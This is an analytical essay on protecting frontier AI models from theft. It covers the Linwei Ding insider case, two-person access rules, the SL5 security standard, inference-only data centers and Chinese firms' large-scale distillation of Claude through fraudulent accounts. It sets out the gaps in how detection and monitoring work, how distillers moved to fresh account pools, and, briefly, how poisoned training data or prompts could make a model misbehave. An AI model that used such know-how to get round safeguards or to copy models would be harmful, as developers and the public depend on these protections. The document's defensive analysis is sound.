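The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer is that by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese startup offered to make him chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own startup, and he did not tell Google about the offer or the company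 he founded.

The uploads totaled more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets, according to The Wire China, a news outlet that covered the trial. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the secrets concerned Google's custom AI chips, the networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

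Google logged file transfers, monitored some data leaving its network, and limited sensitive documents to staff who needed them for their work. It also had a system to compare where employees scanned their badges with where their accounts logged in.

In early December 2023 Google noticed a separate batch of 66 uploads. An investigator questioned Ding by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted the files, and closed the case. Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented his startup at an investor event in Beijing. Google then searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after they began.

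The badge check should have raised an alarm sooner. An intern scanned Ding's badge at his California office on three days that December, so the records showed him there while he was in China. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch with his laptop's location. The high baseline requires comparing logs with physical records, but an assessor who found Google's system in place might well have marked that control as satisfied.

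The volume of logged activity was part of the problem. A Google system that tracks uploads and downloads records about six million events a day. At that rate, Ding's roughly 1,200 documents would have been among some two billion events during the period when he was uploading. Software that wrongly flagged one harmless event in 10,000 (a hypothetical rate) would produce 600 false alarms a day.

Logging did help once Google knew whom to investigate, but the logs' value depended on how long Google kept them. The developer in the earlier AU-4 example, which keeps its logs for twelve months, would have passed its assessment. But by December 2023 it would have lost the records from May to July 2022, when Ding uploaded nearly 600 of the documents.

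Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense intelligence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's insider-threat work "horrific". That may be fair, but few AI developers can assume they would have done better, because Google is one of the best-resourced companies in the field.

### What the courts found

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence on that point and upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in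 restitution, Miller (2026) reported. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On this evidence, Ding was a disloyal insider with business ambitions, not a proven agent of the Chinese state. He had applied to a government-sponsored talent program and named state-owned companies as prospective customers. But a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out. The defense also noted that prosecutors had no evidence that he passed the files to anyone.

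The case still offers indirect evidence about theft by states. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If such a poorly executed theft could go unnoticed for 19 months, an insider with an intelligence service's help could probably do at least as well against similar monitoring. The inference is stronger for algorithmic insights than for weights, because a cap on outgoing data that would stop a weights file of several terabytes would not affect 14,000 pages.

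### Snowden and the limits of clearance

Intelligence agencies might be expected to screen and watch their people better than an ordinary company like Google, but they can also fail to stop an insider. The standard example is Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency with a top-secret clearance, who copied a large number of classified documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. The agency had background investigations, classified networks and the threat of long prison terms, none of which a private developer can fully match.

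Snowden says he acted on conscience, and many people regard him as a whistleblower. His motive does not matter for access control, because one trusted person was able to take the material alone. His case shows that clearance and a classified environment are not enough, though they may still be useful, since nobody can count the leaks they have prevented.

In response, Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators, and he later announced plans to cut their number by about 90%. Both measures limit what any one person can do without requiring the agency to guess who will betray it.

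### Why the number of access holders matters

Suppose that 1,000 people can reach a developer's weights, and that each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. (The 0.1% is invented.) The chance that none is compromised is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 36.8%. The chance that exactly one is compromised is

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 36.8%.

That leaves about 26% for two or more. With only 50 access holders, the same method gives much lower figures.

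| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |

If any access holder can hand over the weights alone, the middle column gives the developer's risk. If a two-person rule means the attacker needs two access holders, the right-hand column gives the risk. With 1,000 access holders, the rule alone only lowers the risk from 63% to 26%. Cutting access to 50 people without the rule lowers it to 4.9%. Doing both lowers it to 0.12%, about one five-hundredth of the original 63%.

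The 26% risk applies if two compromised people can approve each other's requests. If the system instead picks the approver at random from the other 999 people, a compromised requester has a 0.1% chance of drawing another compromised person. On average, one of the 1,000 people is compromised, so the overall risk falls to about 0.1% if each compromised person tries once. NIST's catalog similarly advises organizations to consider rotating approval duties to reduce collusion.

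A second person can also help a thief without being compromised. The intern who scanned Ding's badge testified that Ding had not told her he was going to China to raise money, and that it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for colleagues. If approvers in the group of 50 approve half of all requests without checking them, one compromised person is enough half the time. The risk is then about 2.4%, roughly 20 times the figure in the table. A developer therefore has to give approvers the time and information to judge a request, and must not penalize them for refusing one.

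Deliberate targeting causes a deeper problem because it breaks the calculation's assumption that people are compromised independently. A state that knows it needs two people will try to get two. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a state mounts an operation able to compromise any two access holders it picks. The risk for the group of 50 rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and cutting the group to ten would still leave it at about 1%. As with a software flaw that opens every layer of defense, the shared cause sets a minimum risk that reducing the group size or each person's individual risk would not lower.

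A smaller group is easier for an attacker to study, though it also leaves the developer with fewer people to protect. Choosing the two approvers from different teams and countries could lower the minimum risk, because the attacker would then need to succeed in two separate settings.

An even better safeguard is to ensure that nobody can copy the weights in the ordinary course of work. Few uses of a model require the full file, so researchers and other staff can use the model through the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND suggests. Some administrators would still need deeper access to keep the system running. Insiders with that access are hard enough to guard against that Anthropic narrowed its own standard on this point in 2025.

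### Vetting and suspicion by national origin

Intrusive vetting can drive AI researchers away, because questions about family, money and foreign contacts are unwelcome and researchers with other job offers can leave to avoid them. An employer worried that staff could be pressured through relatives abroad may also be tempted to treat everyone with family in certain countries as a suspect.

Critics made this complaint about the China Initiative, a program the US Justice Department began in 2018 to pursue Chinese economic espionage. The Wire China describes a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, which rights groups criticized. The department ended the program in 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who announced the decision, said he had found no bias in the cases but conceded that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

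Excluding people by origin also improves security less than it may seem to. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 access holders have close relatives in a country of concern, and that this makes them ten times as likely as the others to be compromised, at 1% each. These figures are invented, and the tenfold difference is deliberately harsh. On average, two of the 200 would be compromised, so excluding them all would remove 198 innocent people. The developer would lose a fifth of these staff, and the chance of having at least one compromised insider would still be 55%, down from 94%.

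Treating employees with suspicion can also discourage them from reporting threats. A threatened employee is often the only person in the company who knows about the threat, and has good reason to say nothing if reporting it means losing access, a promotion or the job. A developer that wants employees to report coercion has to promise them help and keep that promise.

Two-person approval avoids much of this because it applies to everyone, whatever their background. It also protects staff, because a person who cannot hand over the weights alone is less useful to someone making threats. This protection only works if outsiders know about the rule, which is a reason to publish it.

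Some vetting is still necessary because a planted insider could otherwise become an approver. But a developer can limit the most intrusive checks to people with deep access, so reducing that group from 1,000 to 50 also spares 950 employees those checks. The protection is weaker for algorithmic insights, because many researchers need to know the techniques they work with, and an employee under threat can describe one from memory without anyone's approval.

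## Security standards written for the strongest attackers, and how far AI developers are from them

A defender of control catalogs can reply that the critics have picked the wrong list, because NIST did not write its high baseline for a company that a foreign intelligence service is determined to steal from. Many controls have blanks for the organization to fill in, and many of the most useful ones are optional. An organization could fill in the blanks and choose the options to produce a list of controls designed for an OC5 operation.

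### An overlay for OC5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started to write that list in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their standard is an overlay on SP 800-53 and takes its threat model almost word for word from RAND's OC5. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025 and has a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from the leading AI developers. The people thanked in the acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, but they do not necessarily endorse the contents.

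The task force wants developers to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to, starting in 2028 or 2029. Most of the work has to happen long before that decision, because a company cannot put up a shielded building, redesign a chip or vet a workforce in six months. The first version, preliminary draft 0.1, therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare. The web edition, SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), lists 43 controls in 10 of the catalog's 20 families. These are in addition to most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. A later version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

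Some of the 43 are controls that the high baseline leaves out. Others are already in the baseline, and the overlay gives them stricter values.

| Control | In the high baseline? | What the SL5 overlay specifies |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), two-person approval | No | For any operation on the weights, one of the two must be a weight custodian, the most heavily vetted grade of staff |
| PE-3(8), entry vestibules with interlocking doors | No | At every entrance and exit of a protected zone |
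| AC-4(15), screening of incoming data | No | For anything an AI model might take in, from training data to prompts |
| PS-3, personnel screening | Yes | Repeat checks every 18 months for the lowest grade and every 13 for the highest |
| CM-7(5), approved software only | Yes | Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run next to the weights |
| IA-3, device authentication | Yes | AI chips must prove their identity to one another before exchanging data |

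The two-person rule fills the most serious gap in the baseline's protection against coerced insiders. Thiergart and colleagues justify it partly on the grounds that a company cannot investigate its staff the way a government can.

The overlay also sets rules for staff contracts. Employees in the middle grade must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those in the next grade up must give notice of travel. Linwei Ding did not tell Google about his job offer from a Chinese startup or the company he founded. Rules like these might have given Google clearer grounds to act once it suspected him, but they would not have exposed him, because they rely on employees to tell the truth.

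Physical construction is the only area where the requirements go outside the SP 800-53 catalog. The catalog has no direct equivalent for much of what they cover, so they draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive material. Critics who say the catalog is missing some controls are right about physical construction.

### How the design would work

An SL5 developer would do its research and training on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in smaller enclosures within that network, called Weight Enclaves. A researcher could try out new code on the wider network, but someone would have to test and sign the code before it could access the weights. Many researchers like to write and run code interactively, but nobody could do that inside an enclave.

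Each enclave would occupy a single building, and hardware would cap how much data could leave it. Someone would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted storage. This is a problem for a developer that spreads one training run over several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data all the time. The paper speculates that for some kinds of training, sites could exchange updates once a day by physical delivery, but it concedes that training across several sites may be infeasible under the rule.

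The protected zones would have no windows unless a safety code required them, no wireless devices, and at least two authorized people present at all times. The computers that process the weights would be kept in shielded racks, because electronic equipment gives off signals that a state can pick up and interpret. The racks would have to weaken those signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

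The overlay requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on any network link between two SL5 sites. This is meant to keep a single flaw from defeating both layers of encryption, although products from different suppliers may still contain the same chip or software library.

This list is much stronger than the high baseline. The data cap is supposed to work even if every other measure fails, whether the intruder used a zero-day or a stolen password.

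### What the standard leaves unsettled

Thiergart and colleagues define SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations. They list several reasons for making such a modest claim. They do not know whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a top state, even with several encryption devices in series.

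The hardware is not ready either. The overlay calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of that protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chipmakers generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A developer that wants better chips has to persuade a manufacturer years before delivery, while the design can still change.

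An attacker could hide material in training data or prompts that makes a model misbehave, so the overlay requires developers to detect such material and keep it out. But according to the overlay, the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A developer could meet the control by installing the best detector on the market, holding all outside data in a separate staging area, and paying for further research. It would still be open to the attack, even though the standard was written for OC5.

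The overlay also retains some familiar weaknesses of compliance. It lets the developer decide some details, such as exactly which commands need two-person approval and how sensitive the detectors should be. It also lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the protected zones, and a company under commercial pressure may be less strict with itself than an outside examiner would be.

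The standard is meant mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, because such a developer would have the models most worth stealing. But Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, the first year in which SL5 might be available. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, judges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after automated researchers do.

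The delay matters because adopting SL5 later cannot recover weights already stolen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state has a 10% chance each year of stealing a developer's weights at today's level of security. Over two years of preparation, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the developer then takes six months to switch to SL5, the chance rises to about 23%. An early theft may do less harm than a late one, because a model loses value as newer ones appear.

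### A building that only runs finished models

The SL5 Standard is hard to meet partly because it has to accommodate research. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions, is simpler to secure because nobody needs to experiment with new code. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that do only inference.

The design divides a data center into strictly separated parts and joins them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, with no path back. An attacker who takes over the software at either end still cannot make the diode carry data the wrong way. But an inference center has to send out answers, so at least one path must lead out of the building, and operators still need to control what travels along it.

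For the most critical parts, RAND wants formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that a component does what its specification requires. A proof can rule out whole classes of flaw, including undiscovered ones that patching cannot fix. But it doesn't catch mistakes in the specification, and it assumes that the hardware matches the design. RAND also wants each component to have as few features as possible, so that there is less to prove and less to attack.

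The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A company that sells its model to millions of customers and changes its software every week could hardly work this way. RAND accepts that these constraints limit the design's general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Within those limits, RAND is more optimistic than it was in 2024, when it thought SL5 was not yet achievable. It now says developers could build secure inference centers today with proven technology. This is an engineering judgment about a design, and RAND recommends detailed plans and prototypes as the next steps. If a developer trains a model on an ordinary corporate network, a thief can still steal the weights before they are moved into an SL5 building.

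### Who would pay for it

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights, argues that AI companies will not reach SL5 by themselves, for two economic reasons. A company suffers only part of the harm when someone steals or tampers with its model, and a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind them.

Nevo proposes a two- to three-year US government program, led from the White House and involving the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and several other agencies. It would include research that no single company has much reason to fund, such as tools for rewriting insecure software and ways to make AI chips resist tampering. The government would also build small pilot data centers for inference, and full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars would follow. The government would own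 the full-scale facilities and private partners would help run them, much as at the national laboratories. Nevo also wants intelligence agencies to attack the most important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days and physical break-ins, because commercial testers cannot imitate a state.

Like the task force, Nevo cares more about having SL5 ready than about using it immediately. This makes the proposal easier to accept, because preparing tools in advance doesn't slow anyone down, but it also postpones the difficult question of who decides to switch SL5 on. The economic pressures that now keep companies from investing in security would remain once the tools were ready, and would probably be stronger for a company about to automate its own research.

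Other proposals are less demanding. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends using federal procurement rules to make companies report security incidents. It also recommends that the Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage the use of Chinese components.

### NIST's own overlays

NIST is also writing AI overlays, but for a much more ordinary attacker. They would cover several kinds of system, including groups of AI agents. NIST also plans an overlay for AI developers, which would link SP 800-53 controls to the parts of a model that earlier guidance marked as critical for security.

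NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) covers the training, deployment and maintenance of predictive AI models, which classify or forecast. It assumes that the system is moderate-impact and that the organization has already put the moderate baseline in place. An AI developer protecting its weights would rate its system high-impact, so the outline starts one level below the baseline the developer needs.

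For most users this is a sensible assumption. A hospital that uses a model to forecast bed demand does not need to plan for a billion-dollar intelligence operation. The overlays are also voluntary, and NIST invites organizations to adopt whichever of its suggestions they like. A developer could gain something by applying an overlay on top of the high baseline. But a policymaker who required AI companies to follow NIST's AI overlays to keep out foreign intelligence services would be relying on documents written for another purpose.

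In July, NIST also published the first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines the threats to AI data centers and the gaps in their security. The draft draws on NIST's work on supercomputers and offers what it calls basic recommendations.

### Where developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, formerly of the US National Security Council, has examined both companies' security and said on the record that neither was fully at SL3.

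Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had described the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some merit, since outsiders may not know about defenses that a company keeps secret. But they may also miss weaknesses that only insiders can see, so the rating could be too low or too high. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, also puts the leading developers at roughly SL3.

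However, Anthropic's own account supports the more important finding, that it is not secure against states. According to Faisal, the company's August 2026 risk report described sophisticated insiders and states that use novel chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer, including Anthropic, had good enough security to stop them, and that it was investing heavily to get there. A company about to sell shares to the public has little reason to exaggerate this weakness, so the admission is better evidence than an anonymous rating.

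The exclusion of sophisticated insiders also makes the reported rating more believable. RAND's SL3 is meant to protect against insiders as well as crime syndicates. A developer that does not claim to stop its most capable insiders would struggle to show that it fully met SL3, even with excellent defenses against outside hackers.

Intruders have sometimes succeeded without a state's resources. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology. It also reports that in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview, unauthorized users reached the model through access the company had given to a contractor. Unauthorized access is much less serious than theft of the weights because the company can cut it off, but the incident shows how much a developer's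 security depends on that of its suppliers.

### How the commitments changed

In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its most capable models by adding a footnote to its safety policy. The standard no longer required Anthropic to defend against employees who already had access to the systems that process the model weights. Anthropic regarded the change as a small clarification, but its importance depends on how many employees have that access, which outsiders do not know.

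The July 2026 version of the policy instead recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4, without committing Anthropic to do so alone. Nevo's point about competition explains why a company might take this position, since one that isolated its network and slowed its research would lose ground to rivals that did neither. But if every developer waits for the others, none will reach SL4, and a security team has a weaker case for demanding changes under a recommendation than under a deadline.

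Under its framework, as Nevo described it in 2025, Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 should stop individual professional hackers but not crime syndicates or insiders. Nevo found no specific security commitments in OpenAI's 2025 framework, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic's policy was the most ambitious of the three, but it didn't cover the strongest attackers either.

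Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that stronger security would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can see, both of which could delay new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. If competition is the main obstacle, a requirement is more promising than a recommendation because it slows all domestic rivals at once, though it would not slow foreign ones.

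### Whether the standard answers the critics

The SL5 Standard shows that a list of controls can describe a serious defense against a top state, contrary to the most extreme version of the critics' argument. Its controls include isolation, data caps and two-person approval, none of which depends on knowing the attacker's method in advance. The components of RAND's inference center, whose properties engineers can prove, support the same conclusion.

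Compliance remains weak evidence of security against the strongest states for every developer operating today. None has met the SL5 Standard, which is not yet complete. Nobody knows how strong the evidence from passing it would be, either. That depends on how often systems that a top state could break into would also pass, which nobody can estimate until systems that meet the standard exist and somebody has tried to break into them.

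Passing an SL5 assessment would probably still mean more than passing one against the high baseline, because an assessor can verify some of the SL5 controls by direct measurement. Hardware that limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day limits a spy as much as an engineer, provided that nobody can tamper with it. But an assessor cannot directly measure whether a weight custodian would resist a threat to their family. So even at SL5, the physical limits on data deserve more confidence than the vetting of people.

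The isolated network also suits only part of a developer's business. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival could learn from them. An isolated developer can keep those outputs inside its network, but a company that sells its model to the public has to release them. Thiergart and colleagues expect an isolated developer to earn more from its own automated research than from customers.

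## Training a rival model on a model's answers

Every answer that a company's AI model gives a paying customer is a small sample of what the model can do. In distillation, someone collects enough of these answers to train another model. Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model trained on them the student.

Most distillation is harmless. Developers distill their own large models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and academics distill models whose owners allow it. Some distillation breaks a contract, such as when a customer pays for a model under its own name and trains a competing model on the answers against the provider's terms. The cases that worry governments also involve deception. Anthropic defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorization, typically through fraudulent accounts.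 The training procedure can be the same whether or not the model's owner permits it.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities nobody thought to ask about. A distiller gets only text and has to supply its own partly trained model, chips and engineers. The result is an approximation whose quality depends on the questions the distiller asked. Distillation doesn't require breaking into anything, though, and the distiller, like a thief, can run the resulting model without the original developer's safeguards.

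### Why answers are enough to learn from

A language model learns to give a higher probability to the text it is trained on. In distillation, that text is the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher fixes a bug in a large program. It reads the error message, makes a guess, tests it, finds it was wrong and tries another. Training on a record of this work makes the student slightly more likely to take each step in a similar situation. After training on many thousands of these records, the student will often work through new bugs in much the same way.

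A student model learns more from the steps a teacher model writes out than from its final answer alone, and these steps are expensive to get any other way. A developer would have to pay experts to write out solutions, or let its own model attempt problems until it succeeded, which uses a lot of computing power. A strong teacher model can also write exercises and grade the student model's attempts.

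A fully compliant developer can still lose capability to a rival that trains on its model's answers, because the system exists to provide answers. Limiting outgoing data does little to help. Suppose a rival collects 151 million answers in three months, the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. If each answer averages 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), or about four kilobytes, the total is about 600 gigabytes, or between six and seven gigabytes a day. A cap of one gigabyte a day would stop the rival, but it would also shut down the product, since honest customers together receive far more than that.

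### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on this practice in February 2026. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, three Chinese firms had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

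In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The numbers were much larger in Anthropic's September threat report, which described campaigns by seven Chinese firms since February and gave counts for five of them.

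| Firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily average of more than 860,000 exchanges is about half of Alibaba's. The June and September figures for Alibaba also overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

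The number of exchanges does not show how much capability a rival gained. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary engineering assistant, to help build its own systems for developing models. Most of Zhipu's exchanges were for cleaning up material it had already collected. Anthropic can see what leaves its servers but not what happens in a rival's training run, so it has to infer how the rival used the answers.

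The evidence that these firms were behind the accounts is better, though outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing matched the company's public product plans. Other American developers have reported similar activity. Google described one case of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

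Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, and that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is true, anyone who tested these companies' models through their online services may sometimes have been testing Claude. Testers can avoid this by running the model themselves when the company releases its weights.

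The most direct Chinese reply came after the June accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, but it does not answer the charge about fake accounts. SenseTime was one of the seven firms that Anthropic named in September. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment by publication.

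### The US government's accusation

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies say the firms extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting by late 2024. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy.

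The dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 US models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At most three of the 12 models existed by then, all from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, all three after the period the agencies give.

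The most likely explanation is that the agencies grouped several versions together. DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025. The later versions could have learned from some of the newer American models, but the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous, could not have.

The US agencies' best-known claim is that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out data gained by distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls this the advisory's sharpest line, because the figure had persuaded markets that a frontier model could be cheap. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, so only distillation before December 2024 could have affected it, and most of the listed models are irrelevant to the claim. The same report said that the figure covered the final training run and excluded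 earlier research and experiments, so it is certainly incomplete.

It is also odd that the models Moonshot supposedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for anyone to download and adapt. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But Anthropic reported in the same month that only one distillation case involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu, which gave up. Moonshot may have obtained the data in a way Anthropic could not see, or one of the two accounts may be wrong.

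This weakens the advisory as evidence of which model learned from which, but it doesn't undermine the general finding that Chinese firms distilled American models on a large scale, which Anthropic's records support separately. It also leaves little support for the word "core", which the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A firm can collect a great many answers and still make most of its progress through its own work. Settling the question would require comparing a firm's model with one trained in the same way but without the collected answers, and only the firm could do that.

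There is little evidence that the Chinese state directs the campaigns. The agencies say only that the firms act "likely with the knowledge" of the government. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded requests to Claude that included surveillance data from a user Anthropic believes is affiliated with the Chinese military, and live credentials for a Russian government database. An intelligence service in charge of the operation would be unlikely to let such material reach an American company. The campaigns look commercial, although the Chinese state could still benefit from them.

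### How much a student gains

Five months earlier, in April, the White House had made a more modest claim about what distilled models can do. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo to government departments, known as NSTM-4, that models built by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. He added that they can seem comparable on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. The memo and the advisory are compatible, since a firm could base its whole strategy on distillation and still produce a weaker model than the one it copied.

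The clearest public measurements of distillation come from developers who did it openly. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, and scored 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5%. Distillation was far more effective than trial and error, at least for a model of that size, since a model DeepSeek trained by trial and error solved only 47.0% of the competition problems.

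Much smaller collections can help too. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the same competition rose from 8 problems out of 30 to 15, while the Gemini model solved 18. A thousand examples cannot teach a model mathematics from scratch, so the student probably had most of the knowledge it needed already and learned to work through problems at greater length. A distiller that already has a strong model therefore has the most to gain.

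Both results are benchmark scores on the kind of problem the students had trained on. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models perform when the task changes after training. In one experiment, models had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Under the new rule, models trained on example answers did worse than they had before training, while models trained by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, improved. This supports Kratsios's distinction between select benchmarks and full performance.

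However, the experiment used small models and a simple game, and the firms can use both copying and trial-and-error learning. Anthropic found that Alibaba was using Claude to help build training environments for trial-and-error learning, and that Xiaomi was collecting data for both kinds of training. A model trained first by copying and then by trial and error might lose much of the weakness that Chu and colleagues found.

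Anthropic is less reassuring than Kratsios. It says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The September report gives no figures for either finding. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for the export controls it supports. The finding about reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic should publish numbers to support it.

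Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios also argued distilled models' abilities may not hold up as ways of detecting and stopping distillation improve. There is some evidence that distillers depend on continued access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But cutting off a firm's access only limits further distillation, because the student model keeps the abilities it has already gained.

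### Finding the distillers

Providers can try to find out who their customers are. Anthropic first tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that distillers had used most. It can now demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of operating from a country it does not serve, and bans accounts that fail. These checks help only up to a point. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and checking those people's identities would not have prevented the sale.

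Detection has to work across many accounts. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of fewer than 900 each. One busy software team could produce as many, so a limit on each account would also restrict honest customers. Anthropic therefore looks for accounts that behave alike and tries to trace them to an organization, so it can act against the whole campaign.

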